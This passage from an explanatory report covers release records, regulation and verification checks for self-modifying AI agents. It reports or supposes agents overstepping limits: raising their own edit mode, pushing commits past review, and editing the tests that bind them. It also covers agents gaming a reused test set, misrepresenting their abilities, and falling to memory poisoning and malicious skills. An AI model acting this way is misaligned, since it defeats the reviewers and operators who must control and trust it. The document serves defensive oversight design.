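| AI built into products under EU safety laws listed in the Act | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery now follows a separate route, in which the European Commission will write the AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

A system lawfully on the market before the new duties take effect is exempt from them as long as its design does not change significantly. A self-modifying agent could lose this exemption through one of its own edits. Its provider could not easily argue that the edit was planned, because an older system may never have had a conformity assessment in which to set out the plan.

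### Lists of software components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027 it will require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the packages the product uses directly. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but authorities can ask to see it.

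This minimum is too low for a self-modifying agent, because a malicious package that arrived as a dependency of a dependency might not appear on the list. The Act probably wouldn't cover the mail-order company anyway if it never sold its agent, but the AI Act also applies to high-risk systems that a company builds for its own use.

Non-binding official guidance recommends more detailed component lists. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft that adds a digest of each component to its recommended minimum for these lists. The same year, the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies led a G7 paper on extending component lists to AI, including models and datasets. An operator who follows this guidance should also list the agent's prompts and memory rules, which aren't needed in lists for conventional software.

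### An agent that rewrites its tools every week

The mail-order company's delivery agent is not a medical device and is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose the company builds a second agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and that this agent rewrites its own tools every week. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the company would need to decide which edits it can plan for:

| Weekly edit | Can the company describe it in advance? |
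|---|---|
| Load applications in batches | Yes, if the rankings of a saved set of applications must stay the same |
| Read a new file format | Yes, if the plan names the formats and a test for each |
| Extract work experience more accurately | Yes, with a pass mark and limits for each group of applicants |
| Switch to another model | Only if the plan names the model and the tests it must pass |
| Search applicants' social media | No, because the plan cannot assess an unknown source of personal data |
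| Reject applicants instead of ranking them | No, because this changes the intended purpose |
| Edit the tests or the approval rules | No, because the agent would be changing the plan that limits it |

The first three rows resemble changes that the FDA, in its 2024 edition, considers suitable for a plan, such as better performance on the same kind of data or compatibility with new equipment. The FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for these updates. It considers such plans more complex and recommends discussing them with the agency first.

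The agent cannot be left to decide which row an edit belongs to, since it could describe a new data source as a more accurate way to extract experience. Both legal systems put the responsibility on the manufacturer or provider. For an American medical device, the FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer then judges whether each change fits it. For a hiring system in the EU, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The company would therefore write, approve and apply the plan. It should at least divide these jobs between different people, and someone other than the agent's developers should rule on doubtful edits.

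If the agent receives its score on the same saved applications every week, it can adapt to those applications without getting better at ranking new ones. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. The company could hide the detailed results from the agent and replace the test applications every few months.

### Faster updates or a blank cheque?

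The main argument for advance approval is speed. The FDA received Imvaria's 2025 submission on 30 June and decided 130 days later. An agent that changed every week would produce 18 versions in that time, and users would have to wait for any safety improvements among them. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients.

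*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The study's researchers call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. They found all four elements they looked for, including a list of changes and an impact assessment, in only 72% of the plans.

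The main objection is that a broad plan approves changes nobody has really considered. "The agent may improve its tools as needed" would cover almost every row of the table above. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes draft FDA guidance for all types of device, which advises against listing "any/all modifications that a manufacturer may possibly make" and recommends "only a few, specific modifications". *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

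The danger seems greater in the EU, where the provider of a hiring system can judge for itself how broad its plan is. A plan is too broad if nobody can think of a plausible edit that it would forbid. The company would do better to start with changes to batching and file formats, and add other kinds after seeing how the agent handles those.

### Which legal duties correspond to which fields

Most fields of a release record have some counterpart in these rules, but few of the duties are both binding and already in force:

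| Field of the release record | Closest legal duty or advice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Component list under the Cyber Resilience Act | Binding from December 2027 |
| Digest of each component | CISA's 2025 draft | Advice |
| Version and parent version | Version history for one type of US imaging software | Binding now |
| | Relation to previous versions under the AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
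| Description of each edit | History of changes under the AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Approval | Authorised change plan under section 515C | Binding now for manufacturers that choose to use a plan |
| Evaluator signature | Signed test reports under the AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Logs of the running system | Automatic logs under the AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
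| Rollback target | A question in the FDA's guidance about plans to reverse an update | Advice |
| Reproducible build | None in these rules | |

The signature that the AI Act requires is weaker than the evaluator signatures described earlier. Annex IV requires the people responsible for a test to date and sign the report, but it doesn't require them to tie the report to a digest of the version they tested. A name at the bottom of an ordinary document would apparently be enough, and an agent with access to the company's files could later alter the score.

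## A complete release record, field by field

A complete release record, unlike the test reports that the AI Act requires, ties every piece of evidence to one exact version, so anyone who alters one part has to alter the others to match.

The four-row manifest used so far is too short for a complete release record. The full manifest for version 42 would also list the permissions file, the model's settings, the rules for storing memories, the agent's skills and every installed package. In the record below, b41c… stands for the digest of that full manifest, and all details are fictional.

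### The record for version 42

| Field | Content | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Component manifest | b41c…, covering 312 components | Build service |
| Parent versions | Direct parent: version 41, 30f7…. Other versions the agent consulted: none | Supervisor |
| Change and author | Diff d713…, written by version 41 after six failed searches (log 17e4…) | Supervisor |
| Source and build inputs | Repository ID 40718, commit 58ac…, build environment 0f6e… | Build service |
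| Rebuild result | Package 77b0…, identical on a second machine | Operator of the second machine |
| Model identity | Weights e85a…, identical to the developer's signed files, with the serving software and GPU type | Operations team |
| Permissions | Read orders and parcel tracking, pay refunds up to $100 in total, no write access to the release branch | Security team |
| Evaluation | Version b41c…, test 5e7a…, 470 of 500 orders correct | Test team |
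| Approval | Commit 58ac… and manifest b41c…, after two blocked attempts | Named reviewer |
| Rollback target | Version 41, 30f7…. It can read version 42's message queue. Refund records stay, and version 42's memories go to a person for checking | Operations team |
| Validity | 7 December 2026, 09:00 UTC, to 7 March 2027, unless withdrawn earlier | Release manager |
| Log entry | Entry 20,418, with its inclusion proof | Log operator |

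The supervisor, as in MOSS, runs where the agent cannot edit it.

The company has to fill in the fields in order, starting with the manifest, because the testers and the reviewer sign its digest. When their statements are ready, the release manager signs an index that lists the digest of each statement and sends it to the transparency log. The log's receipt stays outside the index because the log's operator issues it only after receiving the index.

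Whoever could observe a fact signs the statement about it. The test team can vouch for the score but not for the build. The agent signs nothing, though it can write an explanation of its edit. Different people should hold the signing keys, because one person with all of them could forge a consistent record.

### Why each field is there

The manifest has to cover the whole environment because the attackers of Microsoft Agent Framework put a start-up file outside the agent's code. It should also cover skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a count of 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then in the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. But a list of installed skills doesn't show which ones the agent used for a particular customer. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an inventory of available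 skills from a record of those involved in a run, and the company needs both.

The parent field lets an auditor trace a fault to its origin. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allows this, but ADAS's published records do not. An Ouroboros agent once found a way to raise its own edit mode, and an agent with that much access could also invent an origin for its edits, so the supervisor signs both the parent field and the author field.

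The build inputs must include caches, because a poisoned cache led to malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance. The rebuild result guards against tampering on the build machine, which is how intruders altered SolarWinds' software. The model field gives a digest where possible, because a provider may reassign a hosted model's name to different weights.

Permissions need their own field because they may not last as long as the instructions that mention them. Xia and colleagues point out that a Claude Code skill can have certain commands approved in advance for a single turn, while its instructions may stay in the model's context afterwards. The field also has to cover every way an agent can reach a resource. When the researchers applied their design to two existing agents, they found that shell commands could bypass the rules for the file tools.

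The evaluation entry gives the exact version tested, as Attestable Audits does for weights, because a later edit can make a result obsolete. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns that an automated judge may add little independent evidence if it shares the blind spots of the model it judges, so the record should also identify any model that did the grading. The test team could compare version 42 with the agent's first version, as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

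Files can change during a review, so the approval names both the commit and the manifest, and Ouroboros computes the digest twice. Tests by Xia and colleagues found a related fault, in which the change applied differed from the one shown in the preview. The record includes blocked attempts because a flawed edit may get through on its fifth submission.

The rollback field covers state because MOSS can restore an agent's files without restoring its memories. The Claude Research case that Ge and colleagues describe suggests another reason, which is that a rollback, like an update, can reach an agent halfway through a task. Version 41 then has to finish or safely abandon work that version 42 began.

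The validity period limits how long an attacker can hide the fact that a release has been withdrawn. The log entry makes it harder to show different records to different people. Apple's phones use such a log to reject servers running unlisted software. Someone still has to compare the record with the live system, since the two can differ. For example, xAI's published prompts lacked a line that Grok was using.

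### Which formats cover which fields

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main standards for software component lists. Both can record names, versions, digests and dependencies, and both have optional fields for AI models and for a component's ancestors. Recent versions of CycloneDX can also record claims, evidence and the people who sign them. Companies often leave the optional fields empty.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX to AI by adding a digest of the model file, the source of the training data, the settings for running the model, and digests of the container and its outputs. The format in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) also records how dependencies change while software runs and the decisions made by the "agents" that compile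 the list. Those agents are programs that follow fixed policies, so the format isn't specifically for agents that edit themselves.

Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, produces a component list for skills and a lockfile that fixes each skill's exact version. It leaves signing to a later release. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) provides another schema, ABOM, with a validator and 12 unit tests.

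*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry where people and programs can publish and find agents. The registry stores each manifest under its digest and ties test evidence to that digest. An append-only log records when a version is retired or revoked, and why. The paper lists fields that include permissions but no parent version or rollback target.

In-toto, the format behind npm's provenance, can carry almost any signed claim but often leaves the user to define it, which the table marks as "custom":

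| Field | CycloneDX and SPDX | AI component lists | SkillFortify | AgentHub | in-toto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components and digests | Yes | Yes | Skills only | Yes | Yes |
| Parent versions | Optional | Optional | Optional | No | Custom |
| Change and author | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Custom |
| Source and build inputs | Optional | Partly | Partly | For tests only | Yes, with SLSA |
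| Rebuild result | No | No | No | No | Custom |
| Model identity | Optional | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Permissions | No | No | Yes | Yes | Custom |
| Evaluation | Partly | Partly | Security analysis only | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | Partly | Partly | No | No | Custom |
| Rollback target and state | No | No | No | No | Custom |
| Validity or withdrawal | No | No | No | Yes | Custom |
| Log entry | No | Partly | No | Partly | Stored separately |

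The mail-order company could use CycloneDX for the manifest and in-toto for everything somebody has to sign. It would need to write its own definitions for permissions and rollback. Outside auditors' tools won't recognise those definitions, so the company should publish them.

### The reported success rates

Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" after rebuilding software environments from their component lists at four sites. Only three sites obtained bit-identical containers, so the figure probably measures the share of components that matched. Their 17 workflows had 6,520 components, about 384 each, so a 1.3% mismatch would leave about five components different in a typical workflow. For a release record, a build with even one changed component is a different release.

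The paper also gives two different explanations for the mismatches. One passage attributes them to system libraries that had changed version, and another to sites that had blocked a service for looking up digests. The main workload was a cancer-prediction model in a simulated research environment, which is much simpler than an agent that rewrites its tools.

Their validation software caught every faulty list in a set of 25 files, but the validator printed in the paper doesn't require a signature, accepts any text as a digest and doesn't check for most of the new fields. An unsigned list with the word "none" in place of every digest would pass. When the system matched a component to a known vulnerability, it was right 96.2% of the time, but it missed about one vulnerability in twelve.

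Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills assembled for the purpose. The headline score of 96.15% combines precision and recall. Since there were no false alarms, it means that the program caught 250 malicious skills and missed 20. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program with a 1% false-alarm rate would still have a

0.99²⁷⁰ ≈ 6.6%

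chance of clearing all 270 harmless skills. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 real skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. On that collection, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 980 false alarms alongside 145 correct ones. It is also unclear whether the program's analysis of information flows helps. In the abstract, Bhardwaj reports that it caught nothing that pattern matching missed, but the paper's list of contributions credits the combination with finding attacks that pattern matching alone cannot see.

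Pautsch and colleagues have tested only AgentHub's search function, with eight agents and 24 queries, and signature checks were still at the planning stage. When the system also interviewed agents about their abilities, the share of correct first choices fell from 83% to 74%. The researchers noticed agents misrepresenting what they could do, which is a good reason not to base any field of the record on an agent's description of itself.

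### Checking a release in order

The company should run the checks on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The checking program needs its own list of expected signers and accepted algorithms, because a forger could otherwise supply both.

| Check | What the program compares | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Each statement with the expected signer and accepted algorithms | Reject the release. If somebody has stolen a key, recheck everything it signed |
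| Log | The inclusion proof, the saved root and any later withdrawal | Do not install. If old entries have changed, save both roots and stop relying on the log |
| Validity | The dates, and the number of the release list with the last one accepted | Request a current record. Treat a lower number as a possible rollback attack |
| Lineage | The parent's files plus the diff with the new source | Hold the release and find the origin of the extra or missing lines |
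| Review | Every commit since the parent with the approvals | Send unreviewed edits to a reviewer and suspend the agent's access to the branch |
| Build | The package with the independent rebuild | Do not install. Examine both machines |
| Model and permissions | The weights and permissions file with the approved digests | Block the release and remove any permission that nobody approved |
| Evaluation | The tested version and the test with the approved ones | Treat the version as untested and run the test |
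| Rollback | The target's saved files, and any withdrawal of that version | Choose and rehearse another target |
| Live system | The components in use with the manifest, at start-up and for every answer | Stop refunds and messages, save the evidence, then restore the approved files |

Signatures are checked first because the later checks rely on the signed statements. A failed check before installation is rarely an emergency, since the company can usually keep running version 41. If a check fails on the live system, the company should save the evidence before restoring anything, or it may erase the only trace of who made the change.

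### Four faults that the checks catch, and one they miss

Suppose version 41 skips review by pushing another commit, 9d4e…, straight to the release branch after the reviewer approves commit 58ac…. The build service packages it and signs an accurate manifest. The signatures, log entry and lineage are valid, but the review check finds two commits since version 41 and an approval for only one.

The lineage check can catch a forged parent. Suppose version 42 really comes from an experimental version that the reviewers had rejected, but somebody enters version 41 as its parent. The check applies the recorded diff to version 41's files and gets the digest 0b93… for the order-search tool instead of 4fb8…, because the diff leaves out the lines from the experiment. A more careful forger could compute a new diff from version 41, and the digests would then match. The reviewers would still see every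 changed line, and the supervisor's log would show which version was running when the agent submitted the edit.

A release record can include a test result from another version of the agent. Suppose the test team signs a score of 470 out of 500 for a draft with the digest b0d2…, and the agent then corrects its prompt, which changes the digest to b41c…. The signature on the result is still valid, but the evaluation check fails because the digests differ. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the remedy is to run the test again on the corrected version.

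**A live prompt edit.** The one-line edit described earlier happens on the server a week after release, so the first nine checks pass. Only the live check detects it, by finding 63ce… where the manifest has 2a9d….

A customer sends a message in November that leads the agent to store a false note: "Orders from this address qualify for refunds without a return." In January the agent finds the note and pays a refund. Chu describes attacks like this, in which the planting and the effect can be weeks apart and neither looks unusual. All ten checks pass because the manifest covers the rules for storing memories but not the memories. The limit on refunds reduces the loss, and a log of memory writes would help somebody find the note afterwards.

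### Keeping signatures checkable for years

Judging by the AI Act's ten-year rule for technical documentation, these records may have to last about a decade, and the cryptography behind them may not last that long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms, so their statement doesn't show whether any signature scheme is affected. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had said that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

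Both companies are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Newer schemes can fail too: Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, sensibly measures readiness by the ability to change algorithms rather than by confidence in any one algorithm.

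Every digest and signature in a release record should name its algorithm, so that the company can search for the records that depend on a weak one. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that earlier changes of cryptographic algorithm took 10 to 20 years, and that NIST, the US standards institute, urges organisations to identify where they use cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA has likewise issued guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove unapproved methods.

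Timestamps protect old signatures. Suppose somebody breaks the company's signature algorithm in 2031. They could then forge an approval and date it December 2026, but they could not get a 2026 timestamp from an independent service unless that service's algorithm had also been broken.

The company can guard against that by renewing its records. It bundles each record with the old signatures, public keys and timestamps, computes a digest of the bundle with a stronger algorithm, and gets a new timestamp signed with a newer scheme. If it does this in 2030, it can show that the approval existed before the break. A renewal in 2032 would be too late, because someone could have forged the approval by then. The original reviewer doesn't have to sign again, so the company can renew a record even after they have left.

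Digest algorithms can also weaken, so the company has to keep the files themselves in order to compute new digests. Because a self-modifying agent writes its own files, it could exploit a weak algorithm by preparing two versions with the same digest, then showing reviewers one and installing the other. Preparing such a pair is usually much easier than matching the digest of an existing file. Researchers produced one in 2017 for SHA-1, an older algorithm that many Git repositories use for commit identifiers. The record should therefore give a SHA-256 digest of the source as well as the commit identifier.

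When the company replaces a signing key, it should keep the old public key and the dates it was in use. If someone steals a key, the company publishes the earliest time the theft could have happened, and auditors accept only signatures with an independent timestamp from before then. During a change of algorithm, the company can sign each new record with both the old and new schemes and require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both schemes.

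### Costs and objections

Checking a release record takes far more human time than computing time. In a load test by Radanliev and colleagues, checking the format of a list of about 300 components typically took 47 milliseconds. Even with their automated system, an analyst still spent 41 minutes on each validation, down from 110. At that rate, validating every commit from an agent like Hope, which makes nearly seven a day, would take almost five hours of an analyst's time each day.

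Grouping a week's edits into one release would reduce this to 41 minutes a week, plus the time spent reading the edits. But a harmful edit would be harder to notice among almost 50 others. The company should therefore keep a separate diff and review for each edit, and run the full test and final approval once on the combined result. Reviewers should also read the combined diff, in case the harm is spread over several edits. Urgent repairs can be released separately.

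A company may also object that its prompts are private. It can publish their digests and show the text only to an auditor, who confirms that the two match. A plain digest can leak a secret if the text is easy to guess, however. If a competitor knows the whole prompt except for a refund limit between $1 and $1,000, they can compute 1,000 digests and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before computing the digest:

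d = H(s, prompt)

H computes the digest d, and s is the random value, which the company gives only to the auditor. Outsiders can still see when the prompt changes, but they have to rely on the auditor's opinion of what it contains.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the records. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with their own reference design and found 15 areas that the systems covered only partly or didn't clearly cover at all, 14 of which concerned evidence and feedback. Component lists can also overwhelm readers with warnings. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product.

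A program can read every record, so the company should use one to block any release that fails a check and send only the failures to a person. Detailed records also help when something goes wrong. Ge and colleagues recount that the team behind Claude Research could not tell why their system was missing easily available information until they began tracing live runs.

Somebody also has to respond when a check fails. The company could test this once a month by making a harmless one-word change to the prompt on a test server, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long they take to notice.
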